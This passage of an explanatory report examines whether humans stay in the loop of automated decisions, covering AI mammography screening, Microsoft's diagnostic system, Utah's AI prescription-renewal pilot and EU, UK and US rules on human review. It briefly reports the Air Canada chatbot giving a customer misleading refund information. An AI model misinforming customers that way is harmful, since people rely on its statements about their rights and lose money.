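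The tribunal made Air Canada pay for the mistake but did not require a person to check the chatbot's answers. A year before the ruling, in February 2023, an Air Canada representative had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund until the tribunal ordered one. A human reviewer who can see an error but can't or won't correct the decision is of limited use to the customer.

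### Mammography: fewer readings, but always a reader

European breast cancer screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

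The AI in the trial scored the risk of each examination from 1 to 10 and was not a generative application. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
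|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the trial, by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, reported the numbers of readings, which amount to a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work. The 12% fall in the rate of cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that this rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and the top of the interval is just under that limit.

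The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is also hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up before the next screening. Two random groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer two years sooner can still matter a great deal to the patient.

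Gommers told ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the trial did not support replacing healthcare professionals, since at least one radiologist still had to read each examination. But the software determined who got a second reader, and this consequential decision, like the selection of videos for a feed, took effect without anyone reviewing it.

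There is evidence that the remaining reader was needed. In a retrospective comparison of two versions of the software, the version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a lower score to the other 12.9%. If a hospital let the software clear every examination that scored below 10, nobody would look at the images of cancers like those 12.9%. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers, which would make this group smaller but not eliminate it.

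Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI with and without a radiologist. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and an AI system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. By the trial's standard, neither arrangement was worse than two radiologists. The difference suggests that the radiologist helped find cancers, although the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. On these numbers, a programme with too few radiologists might reasonably accept AI alone, but one with enough would be missing some cancers to save money.

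The Swedish results come from one country and one AI system, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Doctors who learn to read mammograms with the software highlighting suspicious areas may not become as good as those radiologists at finding what it misses.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnosed patients with no doctor involved. The system starts with a brief description of the patient and has to request any other information. Its language models play several medical roles, debating possible diagnoses, asking questions and ordering tests.

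IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference material. On 325 cases of patients admitted through an emergency department, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. The tests it ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians ordered. eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor* describes an earlier comparison in which 21 physicians without reference material scored 19.9% on the journal's cases.

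Most of this ability came from general-purpose models. With a short prompt and none of Microsoft's added software, GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case by roughly $3,000, from $8,400. It did not significantly improve results on the emergency cases. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit from a model that its staff already use to write letters.

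In the simulation, another AI agent stood in for the patient. It answered the system's questions from the case file and could make up an answer where the file had none, as Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains. Unlike many real visits, all the emergency cases had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the diagnosis in 13. If errors were as common in the unreviewed records, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on those.

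The physicians in the study also worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The gap between 83% and 36% is therefore weak evidence of what a teaching hospital would lose by removing its doctors. It is more relevant to patients whose only alternative is a single generalist.

Microsoft compared AI alone with doctors alone but did not test the two together. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, giving a person the final decision usually lowered accuracy when the AI was more accurate than the person. If the *Science* results hold for real patients, a hospital would find it hard to justify a generalist's sign-off by accuracy alone, and would have to cite something else the doctor provides, such as an examination or a conversation about which risks the patient will accept.

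Tests with real patients have begun, with doctors still present. In October 2026, Google published a study of its AMIE system in real urgent-care visits, where doctors watched each conversation live, according to Inc. Russia. These doctors were on the loop in the strict sense, but few clinics could afford to have a doctor watch every AI consultation. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects major deployments in 2027.

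### Utah's plan for taking doctors out of the loop

Utah has set out in advance how a doctor might leave the loop. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company if the field's regulator agrees. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the start-up Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but that Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

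Patients confirm that they are in Utah and answer clinical questions, while the system checks their prescription history. It then either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists a price of $4 and 190 permitted drugs. The system can't renew controlled substances or injectable drugs, start a new prescription or change a dose.

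The doctor's part shrinks in three phases:

1. A doctor authorises every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist.
2. The AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacist, and the company checks 10% of cases.
3. The company checks cases at random.

The pharmacist still sees each renewal in the later phases and can refer any to a doctor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of drugs can move to the second phase once patients have had 250 prescriptions from that group filled, if the company meets its benchmarks and the office approves. An earlier version of the agreement required only 250 prescriptions in total.

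Even 250 renewals is a small sample for judging rare harms. If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate they would have a 5% chance of seeing none (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a drug with a million renewals a year, a 1.2% rate would mean 12,000 serious errors.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

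| AI's recommendation | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

A second doctor reviewed the 65 and approved all but about 22, which neither doctor would approve on the information the AI had gathered. In the second phase, those 22 would go to the pharmacist unless the AI had improved. The state judged the risk in the disputed cases generally mild. According to a State of Utah presentation, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, which is a sensible standard because some disagreement is normal in medicine.

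However, the doctors who produced these figures worked for Doctronic and were reviewing recommendations the AI had already made. Such agreement can reflect deference as well as accuracy, as the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users showed. A better test would have some doctors decide from the same information before seeing the recommendation. The state has begun an independent evaluation. Doctronic also says it can tune the system to refer fewer cases, and if it does, the 91% figure will not apply to the new version.

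The $4 fee creates pressure in the same direction. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, two minutes of review uses up the whole fee.

The strongest objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after the agreement was made. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and the two sides later formed a working group. The board's description of a good renewal is convincing, but busy clinics may not always meet that standard, and the pilot's published results don't compare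 the AI with ordinary practice.

A doctor remains responsible for a renewal even without having seen it. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol set for the AI. The company must have malpractice cover or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. This arrangement gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, but it could also put the physician in Elish's moral crumple zone, answering for a renewal that went out under their name without their review. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract was murky about Doctronic's own accountability.

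Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that, about seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every case. According to the AI office, the pilot runs from October 2025 to October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision. Utah has also widened the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three agreements announced on 5 October, including one that lets an AI system prescribe for mild to moderate acne. For August AI, another company that renews prescriptions, doctors again start by reviewing each renewal before it goes through, and later review renewals only after the fact.

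### Software

Software looks like the easiest of the three fields to automate, because programs can test other programs and a company can usually undo a bad change. By default, Claude Code no longer asks most users to approve each step, though they still set its task and can interrupt it.

Companies still want developers, because someone has to decide what is worth building and whether the tests measure the right thing. Klarna froze most of its hiring in 2023 but exempted engineers, according to Entrepreneur.

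Some technology companies have started hiring junior staff again, or never stopped. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon Web Services employs more software developers than it did two years ago and plans to take on about 11,000 interns and recent graduates this year. The company thinks AI makes engineers more productive but doesn't remove the need for skilled ones. These staff numbers don't measure how much AI-written code its employees read, though. IBM found that hiring fewer beginners left it short of experienced people several years later, and it is now recruiting more beginners into redesigned jobs. Bainbridge had described this problem in 1983, explaining that without beginners who do the work, a company eventually runs out of people who can judge it. Klarna, by contrast, brought people back because customers were getting worse service.

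### What goes with a person staying

Four features could explain where people have stayed: how serious an error is, how easily someone can find it, who is liable, and how many decisions there are.

| | Harm from one error | How an error comes to light | A person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna's routine chats | Usually small | The customer complains | Takes over difficult cases |
| Mammograms | A missed cancer | Symptoms or a later screening | Reads every examination |
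| Utah renewals, first phase | From trivial to serious | A doctor's review, or the patient falls ill | Approves each renewal |
| Claude Code's actions, by default | Varies widely | An automated check or tests find some, users find others | Sets the task and can interrupt |

The *harm an error would do* fits these cases best. Utah's office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and the other cases broadly follow the same rule. But harm can't be the whole explanation, because the Swedish programme removed the second reader from most examinations even though a missed cancer was as harmful as before. It could do so because the trial showed that results didn't get worse.

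*Ease of checking* matters because an employer has less need for a person when software can find the errors, as it can in much code. The expert tends to stay when only an expert can find them, but it is also hard to tell how good the expert's checks are. Customer service is in between. Customers notice rudeness or a missing refund and complain, which is how Klarna learned about its quality problem, but they may never notice a false statement about their rights.

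*Liability* is less closely tied to keeping a person involved than one might expect. Air Canada was liable for an answer that no employee had seen, and in Utah's later phases a physician's name will appear on renewals that no physician has read. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors, but the cheapest way to prevent them may not be a human check.

Volume often determines which method that is. Suppose that reviewing one chatbot reply costs C$2 in staff time, that the reviewer catches half of the wrong answers, and that each wrong answer would otherwise cost the company C$812, as Moffatt's did. The review pays for itself if more than 1 reply in 203 is wrong, since 2 / (0.5 × 812) is about 0.5%. But most people don't take a company to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If only one wronged customer in ten does, the review pays for itself only if more than about 1 reply in 20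 is wrong. At C$2 a reply, a company with 2.3 million conversations a month would spend at least C$4.6 million a month reviewing every reply.

These few prominent cases can suggest a pattern but not prove one. The calculation does show that removing people from small decisions can make sense for a company even when the errors add up to a great deal of harm, because customers who never claim bear most of that harm. Market pressure alone won't protect those customers, which is one argument for giving people a legal right to a human decision.

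## Laws that require a human decision, from data protection to the AI Act

European law has restricted decisions made by computers alone since Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 and is still the EU's main right to a human decision. Lawmakers wrote it with risk scores in mind and gave the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for the companies that build and use certain systems.

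These laws differ on when a person must be involved, and they include little guidance on how to tell whether that person did the job.

### GDPR Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

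A human can therefore review a case before the decision or after it. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year. If a loan officer takes a real part in every refusal, Article 22 doesn't apply. If software refuses them all under the contract exception, an officer has to review only the cases of applicants who ask, perhaps 300. In its guidance, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects similar standards of both kinds of review, but in the second case nobody reviews the other 9,700 refusals.

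It is also doubtful whether a refused £40 refund affects anyone significantly enough for this right to apply, so the right may not cover the small errors that companies have least reason to catch.

The word "solely" creates the best-known gap in Article 22. Regulators reject the literal reading, which would let a company take any decision outside the article by having an employee click "confirm". Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a company can't escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

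A token reviewer can still go undetected, because the company's records will show a name and a click whether or not the person considered the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours. Cigna defended the process as a way to speed up routine payments. Article 22 doesn't apply to American insurers, but a European regulator would need similar timing data to show that a signature was only a formality.

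### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

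If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the refusal properly. The bank had made a decision without knowing how the score worked, and the agency, which did know, hadn't made one.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed this gap in December 2023. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. The effect was significant because, as the referring German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the lender drew strongly on the score, calculating it was itself an automated decision.

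A credit agency may not carry out such scoring unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the prohibition holds even if nobody complains. The agency must also give people meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

The court's ruling depended on how far the score determined the outcome, so a bank officer who signs each refusal but nearly always follows the score may not change the legal position.

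In Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Nathan Genicot welcomed the ruling but pointed out that the same score can be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and only evidence when another bank weighs it against other facts. The credit agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how the buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision.

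"Draws strongly" is also hard to apply. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, its officers may be following the score without thinking, or they may be reviewing files carefully and agreeing with a good score. The high approval rate among Claude Code users was ambiguous for the same reason. To find out which is happening, a regulator would have to read the officers' reasons or test the officers on files with a wrong score.

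The court considered only a numerical score, but its reasoning seems to extend to generated text. If a model writes a two-page assessment that recommends refusal, and the bank almost always follows such recommendations, the assessment determines the outcome as much as a score would. Its influence would be harder to prove, because an officer can present the assessment's reasons as their own.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

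The AI Act imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on how people use them. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit. Article 14 requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Earlier research suggests why each is difficult.

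| What the overseer must be able to do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | People struggle to stay attentive when faults are rare |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Participants in the 1999 flight experiment knew the aid was imperfect but usually followed its wrong advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, explanations made no significant difference to performance |
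| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Managers may question every override |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | An agent may have sent the payment already |

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a particular cognitive bias. But the flight experiment showed that awareness is a weak remedy, and the article doesn't require anyone to show that overseers resist the bias. Johannes Walter, a researcher at ZEW in Mannheim, complained in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

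Article 14 of the AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A person on the loop, who can watch the system, override it and stop it, may be enough. A lender whose software refuses loans by itself could therefore comply with Article 14, but it would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The one strict exception applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could do the most harm, if they consider it disproportionate.

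Having two people check a match helps less than one might hope. Suppose each person accepts 65% of wrong matches, the rate at which students in the flight experiment followed wrong advice. If they err independently, both will accept 42% of the wrong matches (0.65 × 0.65). If the same photographs mislead both of them, the figure will be closer to 65%. The requirement that they check separately is important because a second person who sees the first one's answer adds much less.

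For other high-risk systems, an inspector would have to decide what counts as effective oversight, a problem that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) takes up. An inspector can easily check that a system has a stop button and that staff have attended a course, but those checks don't show how many errors the staff catch. Planting known errors could measure this, but the result would hold only for the system, staff and workload tested. Oversight is only one of the Act's safeguards. Other articles require risk management, good data, record-keeping, accuracy and security, and Article 14 aims particularly at the risks that remain after those.

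### Postponed until December 2027

No company has to meet Article 14 yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days before that, postponed them:

- Stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, must comply from 2 August 2028.

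The regulation's stated reason is that the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were late. Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argued in the September article *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time.

The rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting Article 14. The law firm Cobalt points out that the regulation doesn't specify how large a change has to be to count as significant. This matters for software that gets new versions, such as the mammography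 system in the Swedish trial.

The same amendment weakened a duty that affects the people who oversee AI. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, which they could do without checking what staff have learned.

For now, then, a European who wants a person to decide their loan application has to rely on Article 22.

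### How the law sorts recommenders, scores and generative systems

The AI Act's basic definition applies equally to old and new systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A film recommender, a default-risk model and a contract-drafting tool can all meet this definition.

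The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) partly support both sides of the argument over whether generative AI differs from earlier AI in kind or in degree. They accept that generated content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, much as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would. They explain that the AI Act nevertheless lists content separately because it is prevalent in generative AI, a reason that is more practical than principled.

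The guidelines also distinguish a recommendation from a decision by how people use the output. If software suggests which candidate to hire, the suggestion is a recommendation as long as humans evaluate it. It becomes a decision if the employer applies it automatically, even though the output is the same and the same person might be hired.

Some old methods may not count as AI. The guidelines exclude certain systems that do no more than "basic data processing", and mention linear and logistic regression in this context. It is unclear whether this would exclude a simple default score that adds points for missed payments. Article 22 avoids the problem because it applies to any automated processing.

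Other rules do treat the generations separately. Platforms' recommenders come under the Digital Services Act, a law on online services. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* describes two of its requirements. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, and the largest ones must also offer a version that isn't based on profiling. Both rules give viewers some control over a choice the company used to make, though neither puts a person in the loop for the ranking. This is a little like GroupLens, which let each newsreading program decide how to use the scores.

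A recommender might still come under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, does not rule out that showing someone particular content could be a decision in the legal sense, particularly if the consequences are serious. Hiding job advertisements from some users might be an example, but a poor film suggestion would not.

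The AI Act has a separate chapter on foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Such a model must be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and fit into many applications. The companies behind the most advanced ones must notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that can spread through the many products built on a model. Those duties have applied since August 2025. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

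Drawing the line here makes sense because the chapter regulates the approval of models before release, and a model's breadth matters most to whoever has to approve it.

The 2026 amendment goes further in a technical annex about the organisations that certify high-risk systems. These organisations must state which types of system they are applying to assess. The annex has a group of codes for machine learning that is neither generative nor general-purpose, a code for generative AI, and another for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". Lawmakers evidently expected that assessing these systems would take different skills, which is close to the test of a difference in kind used here. However, a separate code shows only that assessors need particular expertise, since the annex also gives separate codes to older systems for text and for images.

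The high-risk list, by contrast, depends on how a system is used. A company that has a language model sort job applications faces the same oversight rule as one that uses an older scoring system. The legal change is therefore much like the engineering one, with one difference for whoever approves a model and none for an officer who uses it to rank people.

### Human review as a way out of labelling

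Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. They don't need a label if someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing the text and a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets a fairly high standard for human review. The reviewer must deliberately examine the substance of the text and have relevant knowledge and professional judgment. Checking spelling or grammar isn't enough. By this standard, Noy and Zhang's participants who submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited would have reviewed it only if they had first examined its substance.

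Readers can't tell whether that happened, because an editor may have read an unlabelled article carefully or only skimmed it. The German lawyer Joerg Heidrich noted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most* that the labelling rule seems to cover only text that no human has reviewed or edited, and the article concludes that the rule's effect could be quite limited. Requiring editorial responsibility may do more good than the label would have, because it leaves someone legally answerable for a false statement, as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

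A related rule requires developers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. It applies only when the system communicates with people directly. In the refund example, customers would have to be told that the shop's agent is an AI system, but a clerk who sends a copilot's draft unchanged would not have to mention the copilot. The clerk's customer might receive the same words as the agent's customer, but would reasonably assume that a person had thought about them.

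### Rules in Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* confirms that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK's version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the new articles. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

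The Act also reversed the default, so British companies may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A restriction similar to the old one still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. British lenders now have less reason to add a token human reviewer, because they can automate openly, but more of their applicants may have to ask before a person looks at their case.

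The EU may move in a similar direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's rules, and the original Article 22 remains in force in the EU.

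Some of the most direct US requirements for a human decision are state rules on health insurance. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or other qualified health professional. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which applies from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such refusals individually, using independent judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

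These laws require a human decision only for refusals. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests and its software proposes to refuse 1,000, doctors have to review only those 1,000. That concentrates their time on the patients who could be denied coverage. The laws don't protect patients from wrong approvals, such as approval of an unnecessary operation, or stop a doctor from signing refusals in seconds. Utah has experimented in the opposite direction by letting software renew prescriptions, but cases the software doesn't approve still go to a doctor.

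California's privacy agency has written a wider rule, covering significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. It took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about it and in many cases let them opt out. The rule covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a business avoids it only if a person

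1. knows how to interpret and use the output,
2. reviews the output and any other relevant information, and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision.

This is more precise than "solely" and easier to investigate, since a regulator can ask what else the reviewer looked at. But it tests whether people are in a position to find errors, not whether they find any.

### Ben Green's objection

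Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

Green argues, first, that people can't do what these policies require of them. They tend to defer to algorithms, and when they overrule them, they often do so wrongly or in biased ways. Second, he argues that the policies make flawed systems acceptable, because a government can answer objections to an unreliable risk score by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If that official can't catch the errors, the public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the agency that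 bought the system or the company that sold it. Elish had described the same shift of blame, but Green holds the law partly responsible for it.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Article 14 requires a company to enable people to oversee its system, whereas Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency to show that people can oversee it.

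The first step of the argument is well supported but too general. Skilled people improve some systems, as the participants who classified birds did, and Yan's participants stopped most of the excessive actions they saw. Green can accept this, because an agency with such evidence would pass his test. But an argument against a particular human check needs evidence from tests of that check.

Institutional oversight can't do everything that a person can do for an individual. Suppose an agency shows that its benefits system is right 98% of the time, and the public approves it. Out of 50,000 decisions a year, 1,000 will be wrong, and public approval doesn't identify them. One claimant may have lost a payment because the system confused them with someone of the same name. The claimant has information that the system lacks, and a right to contest the decision before an official who can change it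 gives them a way to use it. The official can consider this information instead of trying to outperform the algorithm on the same data, which people do badly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price would add that a hearing can also respect a person's dignity, whether or not it improves accuracy.

This reply supports a right of appeal much better than it supports requiring a human to sign every decision. But an appeals process corrects errors only for people who appeal. If one in five of the 1,000 wrongly treated claimants appealed and every appeal succeeded, 800 errors would remain, so an agency shouldn't be able to cite its appeals process as proof that the system is safe. Green's requirement of evidence before adoption addresses those remaining errors by keeping out systems that make too many.

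His second stage is harder to apply outside government. Voters have a claim to decide how the state judges them, but few people would want a public vote on every bank's credit model. Regulators could still use the first stage. Before accepting human oversight as a safeguard, they could ask a bank what share of planted errors its officers caught and what share of correct scores they wrongly overruled.

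## Who expects humans to stay in the loop, and on what grounds

A law that requires a human decision doesn't make it likely that people will keep deciding carefully. In the wider debate, people often confuse forecasts that humans will stay in the loop with demands that they should. Lamanna forecast in 2022 that applications would keep humans in the loop. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, demanded on 30 November 2026 that humans always retain control over AI systems, because he feared that humans might lose it.

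If people approve a shrinking share of what AI systems do, the forecast that humans will stay in the loop looks worse, but someone who demands that they stay may simply conclude that the rules should be stricter. Some writers make both the forecast and the demand. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their central claim a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription.

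A forecast that humans will stay in the loop can also depend on people demanding it. *What will remain for people to do*, another essay from the same institute, supposes that AI does every useful task better than people and gives three reasons why some paid human work might survive. People could still do the tasks at which they are least far behind, some customers might prefer a human, and for some tasks people might insist on a human in the loop to exercise moral judgment. The third reason holds only while people keep insisting, even when a human costs more. For example, a patient who wants a doctor to approve a $4 prescription renewal might not want it at $40.

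### Slow institutions and work that is hard to verify

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control mainly because organisations change slowly. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate processes that move at different speeds. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, control to remain mostly with people and organisations, and controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's jobs. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

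Narayanan extended the argument in a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* His main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. He expects offices to need a similar reorganisation before they get the full benefit of AI, and thinks it has hardly begun.

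He also argues that AI speeds up only part of most jobs. In software, people decide what to build, write the code, and deliver it, which includes testing it and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI eliminated that third and the rest took as long as before, a developer would get 1.5 times as much done, far less than the tenfold gain some people expect.

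Reliability is another obstacle. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a company could hand it those tasks and stop watching. But if it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years of new models from three leading companies, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can be any two of general-purpose, suitable for high-stakes work, and able to run without people.

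Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative but think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents had written.

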